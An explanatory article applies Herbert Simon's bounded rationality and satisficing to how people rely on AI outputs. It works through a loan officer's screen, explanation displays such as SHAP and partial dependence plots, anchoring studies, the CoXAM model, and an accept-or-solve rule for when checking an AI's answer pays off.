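# Bounded rationality in the use of AI outputs: how people settle for plausible answers

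## Bounded rationality and the person using an AI system

Bounded rationality is the view that people choose sensibly within the limits of their information, time and ability to calculate, without finding the best option overall. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed it in the 1950s as an alternative to economists' assumption that people know everything relevant and calculate without error. Researchers now also use it to explain how people handle the outputs of machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from past examples to predict or write things. Many of these systems give an answer along with charts, scores and text about it, and the user has to decide how much of this to read before acting.

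Suppose a loan officer opens an application. The bank's model estimates a 30% chance that the applicant will default, which is above the bank's limit of 25%, so the screen shows a recommendation to refuse the loan. Next to it are a bar chart of the factors that raised or lowered the estimate, a curve of predicted risk against income, and a one-paragraph explanation from a language model. The officer, who has eleven more applications to review, can accept the recommendation, change it (perhaps to a smaller loan or one with a guarantor), or reject it and lend.

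Making full use of that screen would take more work than anyone does for twelve applicants in a morning. She would need to know how often applicants with a score of 30% default, and whether that rate holds for people like this one. She would compare each bar with the file, in case the missed payment is a clerical error, and consider information the model never received, such as a job offer that came last week. She would read the income curve while remembering that it averages over other people. Then, for each of her three actions, she would list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability and a value (including the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid), and pick the action with the highest expected value.

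### Simon's theory

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, started from the demands that the standard theory makes. Write *a* for an action, *s* for an outcome that may follow it, V(s) for the value of that outcome, and P(s | a) for its probability if the person takes action *a*. The standard rule is to choose the action with the largest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s), summed over all the outcomes that may follow *a*.

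A person who follows this rule must anticipate every possible consequence, assign a value to each outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and have definite probabilities for them. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his evidence for the alternative was also thin, since he relied on "casual empiricism" and everyday acquaintance with how people choose.

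His proposal was to put the chooser's limits into the theory. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, and Simon thought that limits on knowledge and computation belong in the definition of a rational choice in the same way. He then described several simplifications that bring a problem within reach. People consider only some of the options open to them. They replace a fine scale of value with a coarse one, in the simplest case just "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, the standard that an option must meet before the person accepts it. And they look at options one after another instead of laying them all out and comparing. Together these give a stopping rule. With A for the aspiration level:

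Take the first option *x* for which V(x) ≥ A, and stop looking.

Simon did not name this procedure in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of some sixty years of research on the subject, traces the word "satisficing" to his follow-up article of 1956. In that article, Simon showed how an organism with very little cognitive capacity could survive by using a satisficing strategy suited to its environment. The article thus added the environment to the theory, since how well a simple rule works depends on where the organism uses it. The phrase "bounded rationality" came in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

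Settling for a good enough option can shorten a search enormously. Simon estimated that in two middle-game chess positions, the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who looks only for a line that leads to a clearly won position could examine fewer than 100, because she can stop when she finds one without checking whether a better move exists.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level A changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, and as it falls, some options that had been below it become acceptable. Simon called this "a vague principle", and it does not specify how fast A changes or by how much. Artinger and colleagues describe a loop in which a person sets a level, searches for an option that meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, changes the level by some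 amount and searches again. A person can also respond to failure by widening the search. Simon described more persistent choosers as those who look for new options before they lower their standards.

A person may also apply several standards at once. Salary and climate have no common unit, so someone comparing jobs can set an acceptable level for each and take the first job that meets both. The loan officer might likewise want a decision that she can defend to her manager, looks fair to the applicant and takes under ten minutes, without having worked out how much fairness she would give up to save a minute.

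Simon's own example was the sale of a house, which can be worked through with a few invented probabilities. Suppose the seller considers $15,000 acceptable. She gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $13,000, $16,000 or $25,000. She can't go back to an offer she has turned down, and on the third day she must take whatever comes. If she satisfices with A = $15,000, she takes the first offer of $16,000 or $25,000. If she maximizes, she works backwards from the last day, as Simon did in the appendix to his paper. The average offer on day three is $18,000, so on day two she accepts only $25,000. Reaching day two is therefore worth (1/3 × $25,000) + (2/3 × $18,000) = $20,333 on average, so she also accepts only $25,000 on day one.

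| | Satisficing, A = $15,000 | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest offer she takes on days one and two | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| Average sale price | $20,222 | $21,889 |
| Average day of sale | 1.44 | 2.11 |
| What she must know in advance | one acceptable price | every possible offer and its probability |

The satisficer gives up about $1,667, a little under 8%, and sells two-thirds of a day sooner on average. If each extra day costs more than $2,500, her crude rule does better than the maximizer's thresholds, which ignore the cost of waiting. One could add that cost to the calculation and maximize again, and many economists have understood bounded rationality this way, as ordinary maximizing with the costs of search and thought included. Simon resisted this view. He wrote that someone who knew those costs could work out the ideal amount of persistence, but that the central point of his paper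 was that people in general do not know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry from the statistician Leonard Savage. To satisfy the theory fully, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, but he could not prove it.

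Some later experiments support the rule as a description of how people behave. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin. People chose among options for real rewards and had to work out each option's value from several positive and negative numbers. The experimenters recorded which option each person preferred at every moment, so they could observe the search as well as its result. Participants went item by item, moving from lower-value to higher-value options, and stopped when they found one above their aspiration level.

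Applying all this to the loan officer takes one adjustment. She is not waiting for new options, since she already has all three. What she lacks is knowledge of where each of them leads, and so her search runs through information. Simon covered this case as well. A chooser with a rough idea of the consequences picks an action that seems to lead somewhere satisfactory, gathers information about that action only, and drops it for another if something bad turns up. (With a chatbot the search can be of the house-seller's kind, where each new draft is a new offer.)

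A more serious difference is that the value of a $16,000 offer is clear from the offer itself, while the correctness of an AI output usually isn't visible in the output. The V(x) that the officer compares with her standard is therefore her own impression of how good the recommendation is. She can follow Simon's rule exactly and still stop at a wrong output if it looks good enough.

### Two traditions after Simon

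Psychologists studied the simple rules by which people judge and choose, and called them heuristics. The best-known research programme is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's, usually called "heuristics and biases". *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes heuristics as "quite useful" in general but concentrates on the severe and systematic errors they sometimes cause. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. One group was told that the 100 comprised 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior odds with evidence, the odds should differ between the groups by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, but the two groups gave practically the same answers. Even a sketch with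 no useful content (a married man of thirty, able and well liked) led people to answer 50% whatever the mix, although they used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. *Judgment under Uncertainty* covers two more heuristics: availability, judging how frequent or likely something is by the instances that come to mind, and anchoring, starting from a number at hand and adjusting it.

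Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study "fast and frugal" heuristics, often by observing experienced people in situations where nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone their probabilities. They describe each heuristic by three rules: where to search, when to stop, and how to decide based on what the search has found. They then compare its results, such as profit or accuracy, with those of more complex methods in the same setting. They use "ecological rationality" to mean how well a strategy fits the environment in which a person uses it. Artinger and Gigerenzer, for instance, studied dealers in the online used-car market and found that virtually all of them set prices in a way very close to Simon's adjustable aspiration level. The dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, cut it, and repeated the process. They waited less time before cutting prices where the population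 was denser and there were more dealerships.

Researchers in both traditions trace their work to Simon, but they disagree about what a departure from the standard theory means, and so about when a heuristic counts as an error. Artinger and colleagues remark that Tversky and Kahneman did not connect their work with Simon's until 1981. Gigerenzer co-wrote that review and is a party to the disagreement, so its account of the other side may favor his own.

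### What the person sees

An explanation display is any chart, score, text or interactive tool meant to show why a model gave its output. The loan officer has several in front of her, and what she can learn varies a good deal from one to another.

The simplest is a prediction with a confidence score, here the 30%. Such a score is calibrated if it matches the facts over many cases, so that about 30 in every 100 applicants who receive a score of 30% go on to default. A user can't tell from the number alone whether it is calibrated, because a badly calibrated model can also output 30%.

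The bar chart is a feature attribution: it gives each input (a "feature", in the field's vocabulary) a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a common method. It begins with a baseline, the model's average prediction over some reference group, and adds a contribution for each input until it arrives at the prediction for this person:

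prediction = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

The contributions are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model has only two inputs, missed payments and income, and a baseline of 20%. The average prediction becomes 32% if we fix this applicant's missed payment and leave income open, 16% if we fix only her income, and 30% if we fix both. The missed payment adds 12 points if it enters first and 14 (from 16 to 30) if it enters second, so its contribution is the average, +13. Income subtracts 4 points if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, so its contribution is −3. Adding both contributions to the baseline gives the prediction, 20 + 13 − 3 = 30. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order of entry. For models that sort cases into classes, the software often adds the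 contributions in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) instead of percentage points, which makes the bars harder to read.

The +13 describes the model and does not show that the missed payment makes this person more likely to default, or that the prediction would fall by 13 points if the bank removed the missed payment from the record.

The officer's income curve is a partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's output changes with one input. To draw it, the software sets income to, say, $20,000 for every applicant in the data, leaves their other details unchanged, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for $30,000, $40,000 and so on, and joins the points. Because the curve is an average, it can hide differences between applicants. If a higher income lowers the predicted risk for salaried applicants but has no effect for the self-employed, the plot shows one gentle slope that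 fits neither group. The average can also include combinations that hardly exist, like a surgeon who earns $20,000.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, who brought Simon's theory to bear on how practitioners use such displays, separate two ways of making a model understandable. One is to build a "glassbox" model, simple enough to read directly. Decision trees and point systems belong here, and so do generalized additive models, or GAMs, which have the form

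g(prediction) = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + …

where g is a fixed conversion of scale (to log-odds, for a probability) and each f is a curve that depends on one input alone. The other way is to train a "blackbox" model, whose workings are too complicated to follow, and to apply an explainer such as SHAP to it afterwards. Explanations of this second sort are called post-hoc.

GAM and SHAP explanations can look almost identical on a screen, with the same bars and curves. But the curves of a GAM are the model itself, so anyone with the curves and the constant can recompute a prediction by hand, and an income of $40,000 contributes the same amount for every applicant. SHAP bars for a black-box model come from a separate calculation about the model, and the same income can get a different bar from one applicant to the next. Kaur and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin,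 who opposes post-hoc explanations in high-stakes uses because they may not faithfully represent what the model does. They also cite Jin and colleagues, who call such explanations "plausible" rather than accurate.

The officer's last display is the written rationale. A language model produces it the same way it produces an answer, piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on what came before. SHAP bars must add up to the total, but no such arithmetic ties the rationale to the prediction. The rationale may be correct, but a fluent paragraph about a missed payment doesn't prove that the missed payment affected the score. The officer can check whether there was a missed payment in March far more easily than she can check whether it was the reason for the score. Kaur and colleagues suspected that static charts lead people to spend less time and effort on the data and the model, though they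 hoped that interactive tools would encourage more deliberate thought.

### Reliance and overreliance

The officer relies on the system when she acts on its output, whether or not she says she trusts it. Someone may call the model rubbish and still approve every one of its recommendations. Whether reliance was a mistake depends on whether the output was right.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
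|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

A researcher has to know the right answer to fill in such a table. That is difficult in the loan officer's case, because a 30% risk is compatible with either repayment or default, and if she refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Experiments on reliance avoid this problem by using tasks for which the experimenter knows the answer. The person's third option, changing the output, fits the table only if the researcher also decides whether the change improved it.

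The table also leaves out how the person reached the decision. Checking whether an output is correct takes time and mental effort, but an officer who never checks will have the same record as a colleague who checks every file, over any run of files where the model happens to be right.

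## How people get from an AI output to a plausible answer

Most people who work with an AI system neither check everything nor accept everything unread. They look at the screen until something on it makes sense, and then they act. What they settle for is a plausible answer, meaning one that fits their expectations or the most visible part of the display, whether or not it is correct. With Simon's stopping rule, the path to such an answer has four steps:

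1. A question arises. The loan officer would like to lend, and wonders what would bring this applicant's 30% risk under the bank's limit of 25%.
2. A candidate answer turns up, from memory or from the display. Here it is the longest bar in the chart, +13 points for the missed payment.
3. She tests the candidate for fit. Taking 13 from 30 leaves 17, which is below the limit, and lenders do worry about missed payments.
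4. She stops looking, and advises the applicant to get the missed payment corrected and apply again.

Her advice may be wrong, because the bar doesn't show what the model would predict for the same applicant without the missed payment. She could get that prediction by changing one entry and running the model again. But in the third step, she compared the answer only with what she already believed and what was already on the screen.

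People often work from the rough meaning of an AI output instead of the exact output. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) applies fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people take in numbers, in which a person stores a number both literally and as one or more "gists". If a model gets an F1 score of 0.66 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), the literal memory is "0.66", and the simplest gist is "this model can predict" or "this model can't". The gist is the part people can use, but it depends on background knowledge, such as how hard the task is and how serious a mistake would be, and people without that knowledge will still form one. In the paper's small study, with 38 users in the main analysis, people who did better on tests of numeracy and reflection reported that they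 could make more sense of a system's output. The study relied on users' own ratings, so it doesn't show whether they understood the output correctly.

### Anchoring

People usually adjust too little from where they start, an effect called anchoring, so the candidate in the second step has a large influence on the final answer. An officer who would have put the applicant's risk at 15% from the file alone might say 25% after seeing the model's estimate of 30%. Psychologists have found the effect even when the starting value has nothing to do with the question.

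An AI recommendation is usually relevant to the question, which makes anchoring hard to identify. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers saw details of students and a simple statistical model's recommendations, and predicted whether each student would pass a class. Rastogi and colleagues proposed that people stop exploring other possibilities once they have the AI's answer, and that this helps explain why a person and an AI together so often do worse than the AI alone. But a person who always accepted the AI's answer would do exactly as well as the AI, so a pair that does worse must lose accuracy when the person overrides it. Anchoring can explain why the pair fails to beat the AI, since the person misses errors she could have caught, but too much acceptance can't by itself make the pair do worse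 than the AI.

A cleaner test keeps the system the same and changes only what people see first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, did this with a tool that searches cooking videos. The user picks an action, an object and a place (washing, a carrot, the sink), and the tool sorts 30 videos into those that match and those that don't. Students used it to decide whether kitchen staff followed the same nine policies, such as a rule that they cut carrots only on rectangular boards. Four policies involved things the tool detected reliably, four involved things it tended to miss or confuse, such as pineapples, and one was an attention check. Some students began with the policies the tool handled well, and others with those it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video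 segments behind each result, the activities the tool had detected in them, and its confidence scores.

Among the 110 students who passed the attention check, those who saw the tool's strengths first got significantly more policies wrong. The order had a modest effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors. Nourani and colleagues attribute the additional errors to a good first impression of the tool, which made these students rely on it too much. The students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors, but they underestimated how well the tool detected the things it was good at and were less sure of their estimates. Each group's understanding of the system, which researchers call a mental model, was thus biased toward what the group saw first.

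Explanations did not remove the effect of order or help students predict what the tool would do. Shown a query and a video frame, students with explanations guessed the tool's answer correctly 59.9% of the time and students without them 60.1%, where chance would give 50%. Yet those with explanations were significantly more confident in their guesses. They also ran fewer searches per policy, as one would expect if an explanation makes the first result feel sufficient. But their error rate on the policies was not significantly different, so they may not have needed the extra searches.

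*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger, more recent experiments that found much weaker order effects. The 713 participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box to mark a face, and they had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, the boxes were correct in 60% of the images overall for every group, but the rate rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for a third. The order made a clear difference to agreement only when the image was hard and the box was wrong. In those cases, the participant's final box overlapped the AI's by 19% on average in the group that saw most of the errors early, against 24% in the other two. All three groups gave the AI nearly identical ratings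 for accuracy and trustworthiness. In the second experiment, participants believed that the developers had updated the AI between two sessions, and its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how far they agreed with it in the second.

Pesenti and colleagues point out that the students in the video study chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool's results. A difference that may matter more is that a person looking for a face can usually see whether the box is in the right place, even through some blur, whereas a student who gets an empty list of pineapple videos can't tell whether the kitchen had no pineapples or the tool failed to find them. If so, first impressions have the most influence when the output gives people little else to judge it by.

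People can also anchor on the most visible part of a single display. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) reviews several studies of this kind of anchoring. In one from 2020, a confidence score anchored people who knew little about the subject, and they tended to endorse the model's predictions. In another, Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using two kinds of explanation. Participants anchored on graphs of feature importance, but not on explanations made of similar past cases, which they used to assess whether the prediction was right. A bar chart already ranks the features, so readers get a first candidate without effort, while someone reading past cases has to work out what they have in common with the present one.

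### Availability

The candidate can also be whatever the person remembers first. Suppose last month the loan officer approved a self-employed applicant who defaulted within weeks. Today's applicant is also self-employed, and the officer assumes this explains the high score before looking at the chart. She can infer little about self-employed applicants in general from one vivid default, and nothing about how the model treats them.

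*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) classifies the ways explanations of machine learning go wrong. It lists availability among the biases that lead people to misread a correct explanation, which can leave them with a false belief about the model. It separately lists the primacy effect, in which people form an opinion from the first piece of information alone.

In practice, anchoring and availability are hard to separate. If the officer answers "the missed payment" for the tenth time today, she may be reading the longest bar or repeating her earlier answers. Either way, the answer took little effort, and if she keeps looking, she may only collect more support for it. Nourani and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the gathering of redundant information that agrees with an initial assumption.

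### Three ways to sink a passenger

Kaur and colleagues show how a plausible answer differs from an accurate one with the *Titanic* dataset, a standard practice exercise in which a model predicts from passengers' details who survived the sinking. Their black-box model, explained with SHAP charts, predicts that a 37-year-old passenger with a family size of 3 and a $52.55 ticket survived. They ask which small change to this passenger's record would flip the prediction to "did not survive", and offer three options.

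| Change to the record | A reason someone might give | Does the prediction flip? | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family size from 3 to 5 | It is harder to get more relatives to the rafts | Yes | Accurate |
| Fare from $52.55 to $10 | Cheap tickets went with a lower class and cabins on the lower decks | Yes | Accurate and plausible |
| Age from 37 to 70 | Older passengers were less likely to survive | No | Plausible only |

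Raising the age fails because the passenger traveled first class, which outweighs the effect of age in this model. The belief behind the answer is reasonable for passengers in general, but the question was about one passenger and one model. A partial dependence plot for age might even have strengthened the wrong answer, since it averages over passengers of every class.

The fare answer is correct, but the reason given for it doesn't quite hold. That reason describes a passenger in a lower class, but changing only the fare leaves the class at "first", so the edited record describes a first-class passenger with a $10 ticket. The person's reasoning about the ship led to the right answer, but it may have little to do with how the model handles fares and could fail on the next record.

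Some readers may find the family answer as convincing as the other two, because it also has a story behind it. Kaur and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and other people could judge plausibility differently. But anyone can check the accuracy of all three answers by editing the record and running the model again. Kaur and colleagues ran their experiment with practitioners partly to find out whether people do this.

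### How little a plausibility test filters

Testing an answer for plausibility seems better than not testing it at all. How much better depends on how many wrong answers also look plausible. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that an AI is right 85% of the time, and that people accept 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. For 2,000 answers, this gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
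|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,615 | 240 | 1,855 |
| Rejected | 85 | 60 | 145 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,855 accepted answers, 1,615 are right, or about 87%, compared with 85% without any test. Someone who has rejected 145 answers may well feel that she has been careful, but doing so raised the share of right answers by about two percentage points.

Bayes' rule shows why. In terms of odds:

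odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the odds that an accepted answer is right are 85/15 × 0.95/0.80, or 5.67 × 1.19 = 6.73, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. The test affects these odds through the last fraction, which is the share of right answers people accept divided by the share of wrong answers they accept. If people accepted every answer, right or wrong, the fraction would be 1 and they would learn nothing from the test. If they accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, the fraction would be 4.75, and about 96% of the accepted answers would be right.

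Of the 145 rejected answers, 85 (59%) were right. If the person replaces each one with her own answer, she has to be right more than 59% of the time to do better overall than someone who accepts everything.

The size of the fraction in real work depends on whether people can see the errors. In the first of Pesenti and colleagues' experiments, the average overlap between the participant's final box and the AI's was 80% when the AI's box was right and 18% when it was wrong. Overlaps aren't acceptance rates, so these figures can't be used in the formula, but they show that people could tell right outputs from wrong ones quite well when the correct answer was in front of them. A wrong answer to the *Titanic* question has no visible sign that it is wrong.

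### Seven ways of reading an explanation

The calculation doesn't cover what people do between looking at a display and deciding. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to describe that stage in enough detail to simulate it on a computer.

The researchers first asked 24 university students to think aloud. Each student worked with an AI that sorted either wines or mushrooms into two groups, using six attributes such as alcohol content or cap width. The researchers called the groups "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of using labels like "poisonous" and "edible", so that students could not rely on what they already knew. Students saw two forms of explanation. The first, Weights, gave each attribute a fixed factor. To use it, a student multiplies each attribute's value by its factor, then adds the results and a constant. A positive total means Type 2, and a negative total means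 Type 1. The second, Rules, was a decision tree, a flowchart that compares one attribute at a time with a cut-off.

There were two tasks. In the forward task, the student predicted the AI's answer. In the counterfactual task, which resembles the *Titanic* question, the student changed one attribute by as little as possible to flip the AI's answer. The researchers found seven strategies.

| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What the person does |
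|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplies and adds roughly, leaving out small contributions |
| Forward | Weights | Weightiest features | Checks whether the attributes that seem most important are high or low |
| Forward | Rules | Following the tree | Compares values with cut-offs, branch by branch |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Inverse calculation | Works out how far one attribute must move to bring the total past zero |
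| Counterfactual | Weights | Weightiest features in reverse | Moves an important attribute until the answer seems likely to flip |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Crossing a cut-off | Moves an attribute past a cut-off in the tree, usually the first or the last |
| Counterfactual | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeats a change from an earlier trial |

Two people using the first two strategies can read the same display and disagree. For example, alcohol might contribute +6 to a wine's total, vinegar taint −4 and sulphates +1. A student who calculates approximately subtracts the 4 from the 6, ignores the 1, and answers Type 2. A student who goes by the features with the most weight does no arithmetic. She remembers that vinegar taint points to Type 1, sees from its bar that this wine has a lot, and answers Type 1. (Rawshan and colleagues call her strategy "feature attribution", a term that usually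 means a kind of explanation.) One student said he remembered only that the factor for width was negative and the one for height was positive, and that he predicted mainly from those two.

The students may have learned this shortcut from the tutorial for the Weights display, which recommended it, under the label "Possible Shortcut", as a way to focus on attributes that usually contribute a lot.

Inverse calculation takes the most work. One student divided a total of about 290 by the height factor of 90 and concluded that he had to reduce the height by a little over three. Students gave this up when the factors were hidden. The availability heuristic takes the least work, as when one student "did the same change of Sulphates as last time".

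### CoXAM

The researchers then built CoXAM, short for Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model (XAI stands for explainable AI). This program simulates a person who reads such explanations, and it has three parts.

The first is a memory that all the strategies share. It holds small items, such as "alcohol has factor 12", and each item has an activation:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − mismatches with what the person is looking for + random noise

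Each *t* is the time since one occasion on which the person used the item. Ignoring mismatches and noise, an item used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1) = −2.3. If the person used it again 4 seconds ago, its activation rises to ln(0.1 + 0.5) = −0.5. The simulated person recalls the item only if its activation is above a threshold. A Weights explanation needs one item per attribute, while a tree needs separate items for the attribute, the cut-off and the branches at every fork. A person who forgets any of these can lose their place in the tree.

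The second part turns evidence into a decision. In a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, evidence builds up unevenly over time until it reaches a boundary, and the person then answers. The boundary is an aspiration level for evidence. For approximate calculation, CoXAM measures the strength of the evidence, *e*, as the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. The wine above has a total of 3 and parts of 6, 4 and 1, so *e* = 3/11 = 0.27. If all three parts pointed the same way, *e* would be 1. With *a* for the height of the boundary, which represents effort, and *n* for the noise in the person's thinking:

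probability of choosing the side that the evidence favors = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*ae*/*n*²))

average time = (*a*/*e*) × tanh(*ae*/*n*²)

With *a* = 1 and *n* = 1, the simulated person chooses the favored side 63% of the time for the mixed wine and 88% of the time for the one-sided wine. Doubling the effort to *a* = 2 raises the mixed wine's figure to 75%, but the decision takes almost four times as long. Extra thought is therefore least efficient in close cases, where a person most needs it.

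The third part chooses the strategy. For each one, CoXAM weighs the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes:

value = probability of being correct − *γ* × expected time

Here *γ* is the value this person places on a second. For the wine task, with the explanation in view, CoXAM estimates that going by the most heavily weighted features is right 75.5% of the time and takes 11.2 seconds, while following the tree is right 72.1% of the time and takes 8.7 seconds. The slower strategy adds 3.4 percentage points of accuracy for 2.5 more seconds, so anyone who values a second at more than about 1.4 points does better with the tree. In simulations of people who saw both kinds of explanation, CoXAM did select the tree more often, although the tree was slightly less accurate.

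Simon resisted this version of bounded rationality because people don't know how much time and effort thinking takes. Rawshan and colleagues partly answer his objection by having the program learn through trial and error, on four other datasets, roughly how accurate and how slow each strategy tends to be.

### How well CoXAM matches people

For the main test, the researchers recruited 340 people online and excluded another 300 who failed questions about how the displays worked. Each participant did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual ones, with Weights, Rules or a mixture of both. The explanation was visible on some trials and hidden on others, where people had to remember it. The published total is 27,600 trials, but 340 people doing 80 trials each would make 27,200.

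Neither kind of explanation was always better. When people could see the explanation, those with Rules predicted the mushroom AI's answer correctly 78.7% of the time, against 65.6% for those with Weights. When the researchers hid the explanation, accuracy with Rules fell to 63.9%, while accuracy with Weights did not change significantly. On wine with the explanation hidden, people with Weights were right 72.3% of the time, against 63.9% for those with Rules. People found it harder to flip the AI's answer than to predict it. On wine trials, those with Weights flipped it 43.6% of the time and those with Rules 26.8%.

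Rawshan and colleagues then adjusted three settings in CoXAM to each participant, among them the memory threshold and the value of time, and compared its fit with that of simpler programs. One just followed the tree, one just applied the factors, and one ignored the explanation and answered by analogy with earlier cases. They measured fit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a program assigns more probability to the answers that people gave. Random guessing scores 27.7 over 40 two-way choices. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5 across the six combinations of dataset and explanation, while the simpler programs scored between 21.7 and 37.0, with several doing worse than random guessing. CoXAM therefore gave the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 60% on a typical trial, which is better than the alternatives but still far from predicting what an individual will say.

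A program can fit better merely because it has more adjustable settings, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each one. With this penalty, CoXAM still had the best score in five of the six combinations. The exception was mushrooms with Rules, where the program that just followed the tree scored 47.1 against CoXAM's 52.5 (lower is better).

For the counterfactual task, the main rival picked attributes in proportion to their average importance in the AI, as measured by SHAP. CoXAM fitted people's choices of attribute better in all six combinations. But the published BIC values for this task are exactly twice the negative log-likelihood, so they contain no penalty for CoXAM's three settings. Adding the penalty from the forward task, about 11 points, would put the SHAP program ahead in four of the six. (One of the settings governs the size of a change and has little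 bearing on which attribute a person picks. If it doesn't count, CoXAM stays narrowly ahead.)

CoXAM also reproduced each group's average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 for the forward task and 0.72 for the counterfactual task. The researchers had fitted it to these same participants, so the match shows that CoXAM is consistent with the data, but not that it would predict a new group's accuracy.

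CoXAM adds an estimate of which strategies people used and how well each one worked. On the wine dataset, where the attribute values are large and awkward to multiply, approximate calculation was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Going by the most heavily weighted features, which looks like less effort, was right 73% of the time. On the mushroom dataset, where the factors are smaller and the sums easier, approximate calculation did better, at 63% compared with 53% for going by the most heavily weighted features.

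The availability heuristic, repeating a change that worked earlier, usually failed. It flipped the AI's answer on 21% to 33% of trials, depending on the dataset and on whether the explanation was in view, and always had the lowest success rate of any strategy. A change that flipped the answer for one wine may be too small for the next, or may alter an attribute that makes little difference to it. CoXAM nevertheless estimates that people with Rules used the heuristic on about 43% of counterfactual trials, because it was fast. The experiment's design probably helped sustain its use, since participants in the counterfactual session weren't told whether their changes had worked. These percentages are inferred from a fitted model, because the large study recorded people's choices but not their reasoning.

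CoXAM covers a narrow part of what happens when the loan officer looks at her screen. It handles tables with a few attributes and a choice between two answers, but does not yet include GAM-style curves, written explanations or the visual form of a chart. Its timings are coarse, with one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation. The neutral labels also removed the prior beliefs that misled people in the *Titanic* example, so every candidate answer had to come from the display or earlier trials.

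Participants had to predict or change the AI's answers, but they never had to judge whether those answers were right. The mushroom AI was correct on 78.2% of test cases, so someone who learned to predict its answers perfectly and sorted mushrooms by them would still misclassify more than one in five.

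## When checking an AI output is worth the effort

The verification cost of an AI output is the time and mental effort needed to check it. A person who expects checking to take more time and effort than it is worth has a reason to accept the output, even if she knows it may be wrong. Some overreliance therefore comes from weighing the effort of checking against its likely benefit, without any bias in how people think.

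### The accept-or-solve rule

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or set it aside and solve the problem herself. She gets a reward γ for a right answer and a penalty β for a wrong one, and solving the problem takes effort λ.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | γ | −β |
| Solve | γ − λ | −β − λ |

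Write P_AI for the probability that the AI is right, and P_H for the probability that she is right if she solves the problem. The expected values are then:

accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

solve: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

She accepts if the first line is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right decision earns a person 6 points, a wrong one loses her 4, solving the problem herself takes 1 point of effort, and she is right 80% of the time. The threshold is 0.80 − 1/10 = 0.70, so she should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting everything gives her 25 errors in 100 decisions, compared with 20 if she solved every problem herself. The five extra errors lose her 50 points, but she saves 100 points of effort.

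Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, by which they mean following an AI that is less accurate than oneself, whether or not the particular answer is wrong. A fully informed and perfectly rational person would still do it. The gap between the threshold and her own accuracy disappears only if deciding for herself takes no effort, and it shrinks as the stakes grow. If a wrong decision loses 94 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to 79%. But the person deciding may not bear that loss. A loan officer does all the work of reading a file, while the bank and the applicant bear most of the consequences of a mistake. Accepting the AI's answer can therefore make sense for her but not for them, which is why Holstein and colleagues also tested bonuses for independent work.

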